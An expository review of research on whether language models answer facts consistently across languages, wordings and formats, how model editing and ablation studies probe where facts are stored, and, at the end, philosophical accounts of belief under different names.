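Researchers call the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer to one question in two languages its cross-lingual consistency. Like paraphrase consistency, it means little without accuracy. Suppose two models judge whether 100 claims are true, first in English and then in Turkish:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 68 | 35 |
| Right only in English | 12 | 15 |
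| Right only in Turkish | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong in both languages | 15 | 48 |
| Same verdict in both languages | 83% | 83% |
| Right in Turkish, if right in English | 68/80 = 85% | 35/50 = 70% |

The models' answers agree across languages equally often, but most of model B's agreement consists of repeated mistakes. The last row shows what Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) call directional consistency in *Fair Fact-Checking*. They tested eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on claims in English and seven other languages. On average, the models also gave the right verdict in the other language for 84.3% of the claims they had judged correctly in English. The scores ranged from 71.5% for Mistral-7B to 90.3% for Qwen-32B.

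A model that guessed in the second language would still score about 50%, and one that called every claim false would score 100%. The measure also leaves out claims that a model gets right only in the second language. It therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy on both true and false claims.

An earlier measure, RankC, compares how a model ranks the possible answers in each language and gives more weight to those near the top. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza introduced it in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), which found that models often gave different answers in different languages. RankC can detect a partial match when the top answers differ, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

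Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, test whether a new method makes a model more consistent than its gain in accuracy can explain. They sort each pair of answers into one of three states $s$: both right, one right, or both wrong. They then calculate how much agreement the change in accuracy alone would produce:

$$\text{expected agreement} = \sum_s P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree} \mid s)\, P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

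For example, suppose that under the old method two right answers always agreed, a right and a wrong answer never did, and two wrong answers agreed 25% of the time. If the new method gets both answers right in 60% of cases and both wrong in 20%, the expected agreement is 60% + (25% × 20%) = 65%. Observed agreement of 70% would be 5 points more than accuracy can explain.

Some methods have a model work through a question in other languages before answering. In the test, agreement was 6 points higher than expected when the model combined answers from a fixed set of languages, and 4.3 points higher when it chose one language itself.

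This extra agreement may not be an improvement. If every question has one right answer and the grading is reliable, right answers always agree with each other and never with wrong ones. The extra agreement can then come only from the model repeating the same wrong answer more often.

On one set of general facts, models' accuracy rose by about 7 points when they reasoned in the language of the question, and by 16 when they first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. Models can evidently retrieve some facts in one language that they fail to retrieve in another.

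### Accepting and rejecting statements

In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reject false statements as reliably in one language as in another. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by replacing one of the two items it connected with either a random item or a more plausible one. Five models judged the statements in eight languages. The table gives results for two of them, using the false statements with a plausible replacement for the subject. The last column averages the other two.

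| Model and language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 80.1% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 85.4% | 55.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88.4% | 29.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, English | 58.0% | 68.6% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, Korean | 21.6% | 74.8% | 48.2% |

Llama accepted most Korean statements whether they were true or not, so it would score higher in Korean than in English on a test with only true statements. Qwen rejected false statements at similar rates in both languages, but it failed to accept most of the true Korean ones. An average near 50% means that a model hardly distinguished true statements from false ones.

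Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, which may explain part of its drop. Mistral Nemo also rejected far fewer false statements in Korean and Japanese than in European languages, although Park and colleagues report that its developer says it supports both languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no comparable drop, but it had written the test sentences, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers could check the quality of those sentences in only some of the languages.

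### One thing with two names

The leading explanation for cross-lingual inconsistency is that models represent the same thing differently in different languages. On this account, a model converts a question into an internal representation that several languages share, retrieves the answer, and translates it into the question's language. If the Japanese and English names for France lead to different representations, the model may be unable to use a fact it learned under one name when the question uses the other.

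*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 17 languages for this problem, using 2,619 facts that each connect a subject, such as France, to an answer, such as Paris. The models translated both names and answered a question about the fact in each language. The consistency score for a pair of languages is the number of facts a model gets right in both, divided by the number it gets right in at least one.

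Models were more consistent between languages when they were better at translating the names involved. In every model, the correlation between translation and consistency was above 0.7 for subject names and above 0.5 for answer names. If a model could translate neither name in either direction, it answered the question correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

However, a model that can translate the names in a fact may still answer inconsistently across languages. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model could translate at least one of the names in at least one direction for almost every fact and pair of languages, but it answered correctly in both languages only 64% of the time.

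These correlations don't show that poor links between names cause inconsistency. A model trained on more text in a language will probably be better at both translating names and recalling facts in that language. The two tasks also overlap, since both require the model to produce the answer's name.

Liu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they put the subject's English name into questions in other languages. A Japanese question about the capital of France, for example, contained "France" either instead of the Japanese name or next to it. The table gives the consistency scores of five of the models:

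| Model | Original question | English name replaces the other | English name added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Replacing the original name with the English one improved consistency most in OLMo 13B, which was trained mostly on English text. OLMo 1B was the only model that became less consistent, perhaps because it was too weak in the other languages to use the English name.

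The experiment separates the effect of a name's form from that of the language, and shows that the form can determine whether a model recalls a fact. But it doesn't show that the model had failed to link the two names. The English name might help only because the answer appeared near it more often in the training text. Accuracy also rose, from 43% to 56% for OLMo 13B, and the consistency score partly reflects accuracy.

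A better test of the explanation would use only subjects whose names the model can already translate. If the English name helped just as much with those subjects, a missing link between the names could not explain the improvement.

Ahmad and colleagues changed the representations directly. When a model processes a claim, each layer produces a vector of activations, $h$. For a claim in another language $\ell$, they adjusted this vector in up to three layers:

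$$h \leftarrow (h - \mu_\ell)R_\ell + \mu_{\text{en}}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_{\text{en}}$ are the average activations for claims in language $\ell$ and in English, and $R_\ell$ is the rotation that best matches translated claims to their English versions. The adjustment changes no weights and adds no information about any particular claim, so any improvement must come from information already in the activations.

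The rotation raised average directional consistency from 84.3% to 87.7%. When the researchers fitted it to mismatched pairs of claims instead, the models did much worse than with no rotation. This is good evidence that differences in representation cause some of the errors. But the rotation applies to the representation of a whole claim, so the improvement doesn't show that names are the source of the problem. The researchers estimate that slightly more than half of the original gap arose because the activations for other languages contained less information about whether a claim was true, which no rotation can restore.

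### Training for agreement

Developers can also train a model to answer consistently. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this, using a dataset of 58,807 facts in 12 languages. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each: OLMo 2, which had learned mostly from English, and the more multilingual Qwen2.5. Each question had four possible answers to choose from.

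Before training, OLMo answered 1.7% of the test questions correctly in all 12 languages, and Qwen 5.3%. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to these figures. It also shows the change in accuracy on a separate set of questions without answer options, in seven of the languages used for training.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | All 12 right, OLMo / Qwen | No options, OLMo / Qwen |
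|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Give the correct answer in each language | +0.1 / +3.4 | +1.3 / +2.8 |
| DCO | Match answer probabilities across languages | +4.7 / +6.5 | +6.3 / −0.6 |
| CM-Align | Follow its own behaviour in English | +2.6 / +1.6 | +11.8 / +5.6 |
| GRPO variant | Earn rewards for correct answers, with a bonus if all 12 are right | +0.2 / +2.4 | +8.4 / +9.4 |

DCO improved consistency most on multiple-choice questions, but this didn't help Qwen when it had to write its own answers. DCO also raised the share of questions that OLMo got consistently wrong in all 12 languages from 1.5% to 4.1%.

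The GRPO variant, a form of reinforcement learning, transferred best for Qwen and raised its accuracy by 8.2 points on questions without answer options in ten languages absent from the training. CM-Align worked best for OLMo, probably because English was a more useful guide for a model that had learned mostly from English. CM-Align lowered both models' scores on a broader test of knowledge.

Von Rad and colleagues had less success when they trained the models further on translated talks in the same 12 languages. Qwen's accuracy on questions without answer options fell by 8.8 points in the seven training languages and by 12 points in the ten others. OLMo also did worse on these questions, although its multiple-choice answers became slightly more consistent.

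### Questions with several right answers

Different answers in different languages can both be correct. If someone has two nationalities, a model could reasonably mention one in English and the other in Bulgarian. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) therefore compared how often models gave each answer instead of checking a single response. Manev asked four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, open-ended questions in six languages and collected 20 answers per fact in each language, using varied wordings.

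He measured how much the answers differed between languages by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the answers have the same frequencies and grows as the frequencies diverge. The average distance was 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Questions about capitals, which rarely have two defensible answers, averaged 0.13, while questions about occupations averaged 0.41. Small distances are weak evidence that the language changed the answers, because two sets of 20 answers in the same language would also differ somewhat by chance.

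Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was to tell it, in English, to answer from the perspective of someone from the corresponding group. In eight of nine comparisons, this brought its answers closer to those it gave in the other language. The comparisons overlapped because they combined three languages with three ways of selecting possible answers. Not all the improvements were statistically significant.

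Adding a vector to the model's activations also worked in eight of the nine comparisons, and fine-tuning worked in all nine. Manev still judged the instruction the best method overall because it generalized more reliably to other questions. The result suggests that Gemma can often produce the "German" answer in English but gives a different one by default.

### Opinions in different languages

Studies of contested political questions have produced mixed results. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked models in four languages about disputes in East Asia, including the one over the islands that South Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. The models often favoured Korea when asked in Korean but rarely favoured Japan when asked in Japanese. A model developed in Korea favoured Korea's position in every language. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025)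 examined other disputes between countries and found that changing the language made little difference to the models' positions.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), a larger study of newer models, found clear differences between languages. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages, how strongly they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Half the statements favoured Russia's side and half Ukraine's, and several concerned Crimea. The score was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and could range from −100 to 100.

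The three models' combined score favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. The models leaned less towards Ukraine in the official languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably (correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries).

Some of this variation may arise because the model understands some languages poorly. Its scores in those languages might fall closer to the middle, which would look like weaker support for Ukraine. This could explain the score of −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, but it probably doesn't explain the scores in Russian and Mandarin. Chupilkin checked the translations automatically, but did not have anyone independently confirm that they meant the same thing.

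Language also affects whom models mention in disputes over inventions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 such disputes in 12 languages. When asked who invented the radio, the models named the Russian physicist Alexander Popov in 85% of answers in Russian but only about half of those in other languages. They named Guglielmo Marconi almost every time in every language. This is a difference in emphasis more than in opinion, since over 95% of all the answers either named a rival or acknowledged that the credit was disputed.

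### Beliefs, audiences and training texts

A model might lean further towards Ukraine in Ukrainian than in Russian because it uses the language as a clue to who is asking and adjusts its answer to suit that person. It might also reproduce the views most common in texts in each language, regardless of who is asking. Different answers in the two languages therefore don't necessarily reflect different beliefs.

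There is good evidence that training texts affect a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. They also report that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That comparison is only a correlation, but Chupilkin cites the same work as evidence that Chinese state-coordinated media appears in training data and that further training on it can change a model's answers.

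Showing that a difference came from the training texts does not rule out the other explanations, because a model could learn from those texts either what Russian readers tend to want to hear or separate views in each language. Chupilkin's results fit both possibilities, since he did not trace the answers to particular training texts and described no audience in his questions.

Manev's experiment shows that describing a perspective can move a model's answers in the same direction as changing the language. But it used mostly factual questions, and the two shifts could have different causes. A more direct test would vary the language and the description of the user separately. For example, a user could write in Russian but say she is Ukrainian. If she received the answers usual in Ukrainian, the model would be responding mainly to its audience, whereas the answers usual in Russian would be better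 explained by the language itself or the Russian texts the model was trained on.

Even that result would not show a difference in belief, because a model can repeat a common opinion without using it for anything else. The evidence would be stronger if the model's forecasts about the war or its advice differed in the same way when the prompts described the same reader.

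## Does a model store a fact once or several times?

A model that answers both a forward question and its reverse may consult one stored entry for both, or it may have two entries that happen to agree. The same issue arises with rewordings, translations and question formats such as multiple choice. The two pictures predict different results when researchers watch a model learn or interfere with its weights:

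| Test | One entry for every question | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to answer one kind of question about a fact | It can soon answer the other kinds | It may have to learn each kind separately |
| Researchers change the answer to one question | The other answers change too | The other answers stay the same |
| Researchers disable the parts behind one answer | The other answers suffer too | The other answers survive |

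A model might also store a fact once but reach it by different routes for different questions. Losing a route would then look much like losing a separate entry. Calderon and colleagues take this kind of view of the reversal curse, treating it as a failure to recall an association the model has. On present evidence, rewordings of a question mostly reach the same stored information, while the two directions of a fact usually do not. Question formats fall somewhere in between.

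### Keys and values

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Unlike attention, they process the vector for each token separately. In 2020, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a list of pairs. The key in each pair detects a pattern in the text so far, and the value makes certain next words more likely. For an input vector $x$, the layer's output is

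$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ turns negative numbers into zero, so a pair contributes only if its key $k_i$ matches the input.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look for patterns in the texts that activated each key most strongly. One key responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases". In the upper layers, a value's most favoured word matched the next word in the text that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random word.

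This kind of memory maps the preceding text to the next word, so we would expect it to produce the reversal curse. But a single key-value pair rarely determines an answer. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives the key-value memory account as one interpretation of feed-forward layers.

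In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the idea to change individual facts. They first gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the subject's name, and restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the name was among the most effective ways to recover the right answer. Most of that effect came from feed-forward layers.

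Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it finds a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the key produces the value. For any input $x$ to the edited matrix $\hat{W}$,

$$\hat{W}x = Wx + \Lambda\,(k_*^{\top} C^{-1} x)$$

Here $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The edit affects another input only to the extent that the input's key overlaps with $k_*$. A reworded question about the Space Needle should produce a similar key, so the edit should change its answer too, but a question that starts from Paris should produce a quite different key and keep its old answer. Changing a fact in both directions therefore takes two edits, which Meng and colleagues listed among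 the method's limitations.

### Editing one direction at a time

Later tests confirmed this. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark of false facts, such as "Paris is the capital of England", and checked whether models edited to hold them could name Paris when asked for the capital of England. They later extended the study to newer models and nine editing methods. With one of the best methods, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the forward direction and 0.88% in reverse. When they put the new fact in the model's context instead of editing the model, it answered 51.78% of the reverse questions correctly.

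The reverse questions in this benchmark are unusually hard. It includes only facts for which the model already had another answer to the reverse question, such as "London", and nothing in the edit directly contradicts that answer. A model could therefore have learned something about Paris and still output "London". But most editing methods did not even make the new answer more probable, so competition from the old one probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

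Edits carry over to rewordings much more often. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (2026), by Shi, Li and colleagues, ROME edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model worked 99.9% of the time with the original wording and 67.4% with other wordings. The two studies used different models and facts, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 67% and 1%. Models seem to use the edited association for many wordings but not for the reverse question.

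This is weaker evidence about facts that a model learns in ordinary training. ROME writes an association at one key by design, so the edited model's failure on the reverse question shows that it does not use that key to answer that question. Ordinary training could still produce a representation that the model uses to answer questions in both directions.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order. They found that the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever item is visible, and the next few feed-forward layers use the mixture as a key. Rewording a question therefore changes the key somewhat, and reversing it produces a key based on the other item.

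Guo and colleagues designed an editor around this finding. The editor makes many versions of one sentence with different words hidden, then finds one value that gives the right answer across all the forward versions and another for the reverse versions. On Xu and colleagues' benchmark, this raised reverse scores from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. One value was enough for many wordings, but the editor installed a separate one for each direction. The experiment shows what works when researchers write a fact into a model, but training may store facts differently.

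### Learning a fact in one format

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), Elhelo, Globerson and Geva examined facts that models had learned in ordinary training. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies of the model saved during its training, and tested 105 of these copies on 230 facts about such things as capitals, official languages and company headquarters. They asked about each fact in six formats:

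- completing a sentence
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right option
- choosing the wrong option
- judging a statement true or false

If all the formats drew on one store, a fact that the model could recall in one format should appear in any other format the model could handle. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first saved copy that reliably gets fact $f$ right in format $t$, and $E(f,\bar{t})$ the first that gets it right in any other format. Let $E(\cdot,t)$ be the first copy that gets at least a quarter of all the facts right in format $t$. The prediction is then

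$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

The model could answer ordinary multiple-choice questions after about 99,000 training steps. If it could already complete "The capital city of France is" by then, it should also have been able to pick "Paris" from a list.

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. The figure for a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was 50.3%. Loosening or tightening the standard for reliable recall made little difference to the smaller model's figure, but tightening it reduced the larger model's to 33.5%.

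Some of these violations are weak evidence of separate storage. A fact counted as a violation even if it appeared only one saved copy of the model late, and a model that gets only a quarter of the facts right in a format may still be learning how to handle that format. Choosing an answer can also take less knowledge than producing one, so a single weak entry might be enough to recognise "Paris" in a list but not to produce it. When the model could recall a fact in a multiple-choice format, the fact appeared on time in the other formats, apart from true-or-false judgements, in only 3% to 42% of cases. The range was 40% to 90% for facts that it could recall in formats that required it to produce the answer.

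Elhelo and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on timing. They reasoned that if the model stored each fact once, the log probability of a right answer should be the sum of two parts, one for how well the model knows the fact and one for how well it handles the format. In the final model, 23% of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format that no such sum could explain. This fits separate entries, but a single store could also produce some of it, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and so an easier format would help little with a fact the model already knows very well.

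### Disabling one answer and keeping the others

The timing of learning is indirect evidence, so Elhelo and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that support each answer. They worked with four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, and searched each for small sets of attention heads and neurons (a neuron is roughly one key-value pair). Each set had to meet three conditions for one fact in one format:

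| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Switching off the set removes the model's ability to answer |
| Sufficient | With the subject's name replaced by a placeholder, restoring the set's normal activity brings the answer back |
| Specific | Neither step affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format |

The search adjusted a mask, which marks the components to switch off, to make this total as small as possible:

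$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The first three terms penalise failures of the three conditions, and the last penalises large sets.

The search found such sets in every model. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the set for one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same facts in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring a set's activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name.

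Elhelo and colleagues found each set using five wordings of a question and tested it on two others. Different wordings in the same format therefore seem to rely on many of the same components, as the single-entry picture predicts. The main search did not allow sets for different formats to overlap. When the researchers lifted this rule, two sets for the same fact shared only about 5% of their combined neurons. Random sets from the same layers shared 0.4%, so the formats may share a small core of neurons.

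The specificity condition makes these results harder to interpret. If a model had one entry for a fact and several routes to it, switching off the entry would impair answers in the other formats too. The search is penalised for that, so it would select the routes instead. The sufficiency test also leaves open whether the fact is stored once or several times, because the restored activity comes from a run in which the model saw the country's name and may carry an answer that other components retrieved.

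Elhelo and colleagues reply that damage to a route for one format should harm every fact in that format, while damage to a shared entry should harm the fact in every format. They observed neither. Their results rule out a route that serves all facts, but not one that serves a single fact in a single format. They argue that such a route would itself have to encode which fact it serves, so the distinction between storage and access does not affect their conclusion. This is a fair point for a developer who wants to delete a fact, because the developer would have to remove every route. But the distinction matters for what the model believes, since it would have several pieces of information only if it had several entries, not several routes to one entry. Elhelo and colleagues also concede that a set may not contain everything the model has stored about a fact.

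Written reasoning made the models less dependent on any one set. The table gives the loss of accuracy when Gemma-2-9B answered questions about which country a landmark is in:

| Components switched off | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The set for the format in use | 20% to 72% | 12% to 30% |
| The most damaging set from another format | at most 8% | 11% to 31% |

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on the components for several formats. This may partly explain why reasoning recovers facts that a model has encoded but cannot recall directly. For example, a model judging a statement about the Kharga Oasis might first write "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt", as it would when completing a sentence, and then check the statement against what it wrote.

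### Two directions after the curse is gone

None of the six formats requires the model to name a country given its language. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies reversal itself, in models that had learned to do it through one of two training methods that hide some of the words. One is masked language modelling, the method behind BERT. The other keeps a left-to-right model but puts a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. The model can then use the end of the copy to predict the beginning of the full sentence.

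The training data gave most facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward direction. Ordinary next-token training left reverse accuracy near zero, while the two masking methods did much better, provided that they sometimes hid the source, which is the A in "A is B":

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with masked copy | Either method, source never hidden |
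|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

With the artificial facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues also varied which other words they hid. For the left-to-right model, hiding the source was nearly enough. Masked language modelling worked reliably only when they hid both the source and the target, B, during training.

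A model must be trained to make a prediction even when the word order is not reversed. When training always left B visible and hid only the other words, a masked model could use B to predict A but could not complete "A is" with B, although it had seen that exact sentence. Recall therefore depends on which words the model had to predict in training, and word order matters because it normally determines which words those are.

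The models had also learned more than an association between A and B. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a representation shared by both directions. They recorded activity in the feed-forward layers just before the model answered, and measured the angle between the vectors for a forward fact and its reverse. Averaged over 20 facts, the angle was large under both training methods.

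Two distant vectors could still be connected by a consistent step, as "king" and "queen" are in word vectors. To look for one, the researchers subtracted the vector for each reverse fact from the vector for its forward fact, then did the same with other facts in place of the reverse fact. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

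For the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish a true reversal from a pair of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it mainly failed to distinguish reversals from pairs of facts with the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

The distances are weaker evidence than they look. The model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so the vectors should differ even if both answers come from the same entry, as when a database returns a name or a date from a single record. The probe can find only linear patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that a consistent nonlinear connection could exist. Their account of how the methods differ is also unclear, because their results and discussion disagree about which method groups facts more strongly by source.

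The hiding experiments are more convincing because they change the training and measure the effect on answers. They show that training can fail to teach either direction, depending on which words it hides. But the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the facts came from short, artificial datasets.

### One structure for both directions

Some models seem to use the same information in both directions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, the training text stated every relation (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister). For the other half, it left out each person's father and mother, and the models were tested on whether they could supply them.

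How well the models supplied missing parents depended on weight decay, the training setting that also affected reversal in Ma and colleagues' experiments with couples. All the models did badly with little weight decay. With more, some supplied nearly all the missing parents, but others trained with the same settings did not.

To see how the successful models represented the families, Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix $M_r$ for each relation $r$, so that the following score would be high for true facts and low for false ones:

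$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

Here $s$ and $o$ are the model's vectors for two people. A score of this kind has no built-in direction, because

$$s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s$$

The matrix for "husband" should therefore work for "wife" when transposed (its rows and columns swapped). It did in a model that had overcome the reversal curse, where the fitted matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the best of the middle layers, compared with about 33% for guessing within the family. The matrices did little better than guessing in a model that had not overcome the curse.

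A fitted matrix shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Kim and colleagues therefore edited the models, replacing one woman's husband with another man from the same family. Models with and without the reversal curse both learned the new fact. The change usually spread to the answers about who the man's wife was and who the children's father was in models without the curse, but almost never in models with it.

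These edits are the best evidence that both directions can depend on shared information. The training text included the original facts in both directions, so the models could have stored them separately, yet changing one direction also changed the other. But these models were trained only on statements about family relations, and Kim and colleagues have not shown that large models trained on ordinary text develop the same structure.

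### Rewordings and translations

Shi and colleagues looked for signs of shared information in larger models and across more kinds of question. They tested 16 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems. They asked the original questions and versions with different wording, format, surrounding context or language, and recorded the model's internal state just before each answer.

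Each kind of change moved the states for different items similarly. A single combination of shift, rotation and rescaling, fitted on other items, removed 93% to 96% of the movement, measured as squared distance. This resembles the rotation that Ahmad and colleagues used to bring claims in other languages closer to their English versions. Much of the difference between two forms of a question therefore seems to reflect the form rather than the fact.

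The remainder is still large compared with the differences between facts. Shi and colleagues divided the drift $d$ that remained for each item by the typical distance between two items of the same kind, and averaged it over the later layers to get a stability score:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{d}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that an item's state moved as far as the typical distance between two different items. On factual questions, nine of the 16 models averaged less than 0.5 even after the correction. In those models, the states for two forms of the same fact were on average further apart than the typical distance between the states for two different facts.

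Shi and colleagues also took the state from the original question and inserted it while the model was processing another version. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different fact of the same kind. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the network, the figures were 38% and 36%, so the inserted state carried almost no information about the particular fact.

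The late states are largely interchangeable, but this doesn't show that they came from one entry. The answer is largely determined by that stage, so two separate entries that both lead to "Paris" would also produce similar states. The lack of an effect in the middle layers doesn't show that the entries are separate either, because the researchers replaced the state only at the last token of the question, and a model may retrieve a fact at the subject's name, as GPT-2 XL did in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

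Stability helps predict whether a model will answer other versions correctly. When Qwen2.5-7B got the original question right, it answered 83.8% of the altered questions correctly for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones. Frequent exposure in training could produce both stable states and reliable answers, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

How much storage translations of a fact share is still largely unknown, according to Elhelo and colleagues. They cite work by Blum and colleagues (2025) showing that models can develop either unified or separate representations of the same facts in different languages, which suggests that the transformer architecture does not force either outcome. They also cite *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), a study of OLMo-7B's training, which found that recall in a language depended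 mainly on how often a fact appeared in the training text and much less on transfer from other languages. Separate entries could explain this pattern, as could a shared entry that the model had not yet learned to reach from every language.

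## How can an agent believe a proposition in one form and not in another?

Philosophers have long asked how a person can accept a claim in one wording and reject the same claim in another. The question is hard because this is impossible in the standard formal model of belief.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

The model starts from the theory that a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A person's beliefs rule out some worlds and leave others open. If $B$ is the set of worlds they leave open, she believes a proposition $p$ when $p$ is true in all of them:

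$$\text{she believes } p \iff B \subseteq p$$

If she believes that it is raining, for example, it is raining in every world in $B$, although those worlds may differ in what is for dinner. Nothing in the model depends on sentences, so it also applies to a cat that comes running at the sound of a tin because it believes food is coming.

The difficulty is that sentences true in the same worlds express the same set. If $p$ and $q$ are the same set, then $B \subseteq p$ exactly when $B \subseteq q$, so nobody can believe one and not the other. Superman is Clark Kent, and on the usual view a man could not have been someone other than himself, so there is no possible world in which Superman is strong and Clark Kent is not. In this model, Lois Lane therefore cannot believe that Superman is strong without also believing that Clark Kent is.

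The model also implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, however long the proof, because if $p$ entails $q$, every world in $p$ is also in $q$. Mathematical truths hold in every world, so everyone believes all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most five-year-olds know that 2 + 2 = 4 but can't consider whether arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, whether every workable set of axioms leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable).

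One answer is that people believe sentences. Lois would then have one attitude to "Superman is strong" and another to "Clark Kent is strong". But the logician Alonzo Church observed that a person can have a belief without understanding the language used to report it. Lois could believe that Superman is strong even if she spoke only German. Rudolf Carnap replied that she need only accept some sentence that is suitably related to the English one. That relation is hard to explain without saying that the two sentences express the same proposition. Another problem is that cats seem to have beliefs but no sentences.

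### The puzzle cases

The usual example of believing something under one name but not under another is the planet Venus, and it goes back to Frege. People in the ancient world called the planet Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning, without realising that it was the same object. They would have accepted "Hesperus appears in the evening sky" and rejected "Phosphorus appears in the evening sky". Careful thought alone could not have corrected them, because they needed astronomy to find out that both names referred to the same object.

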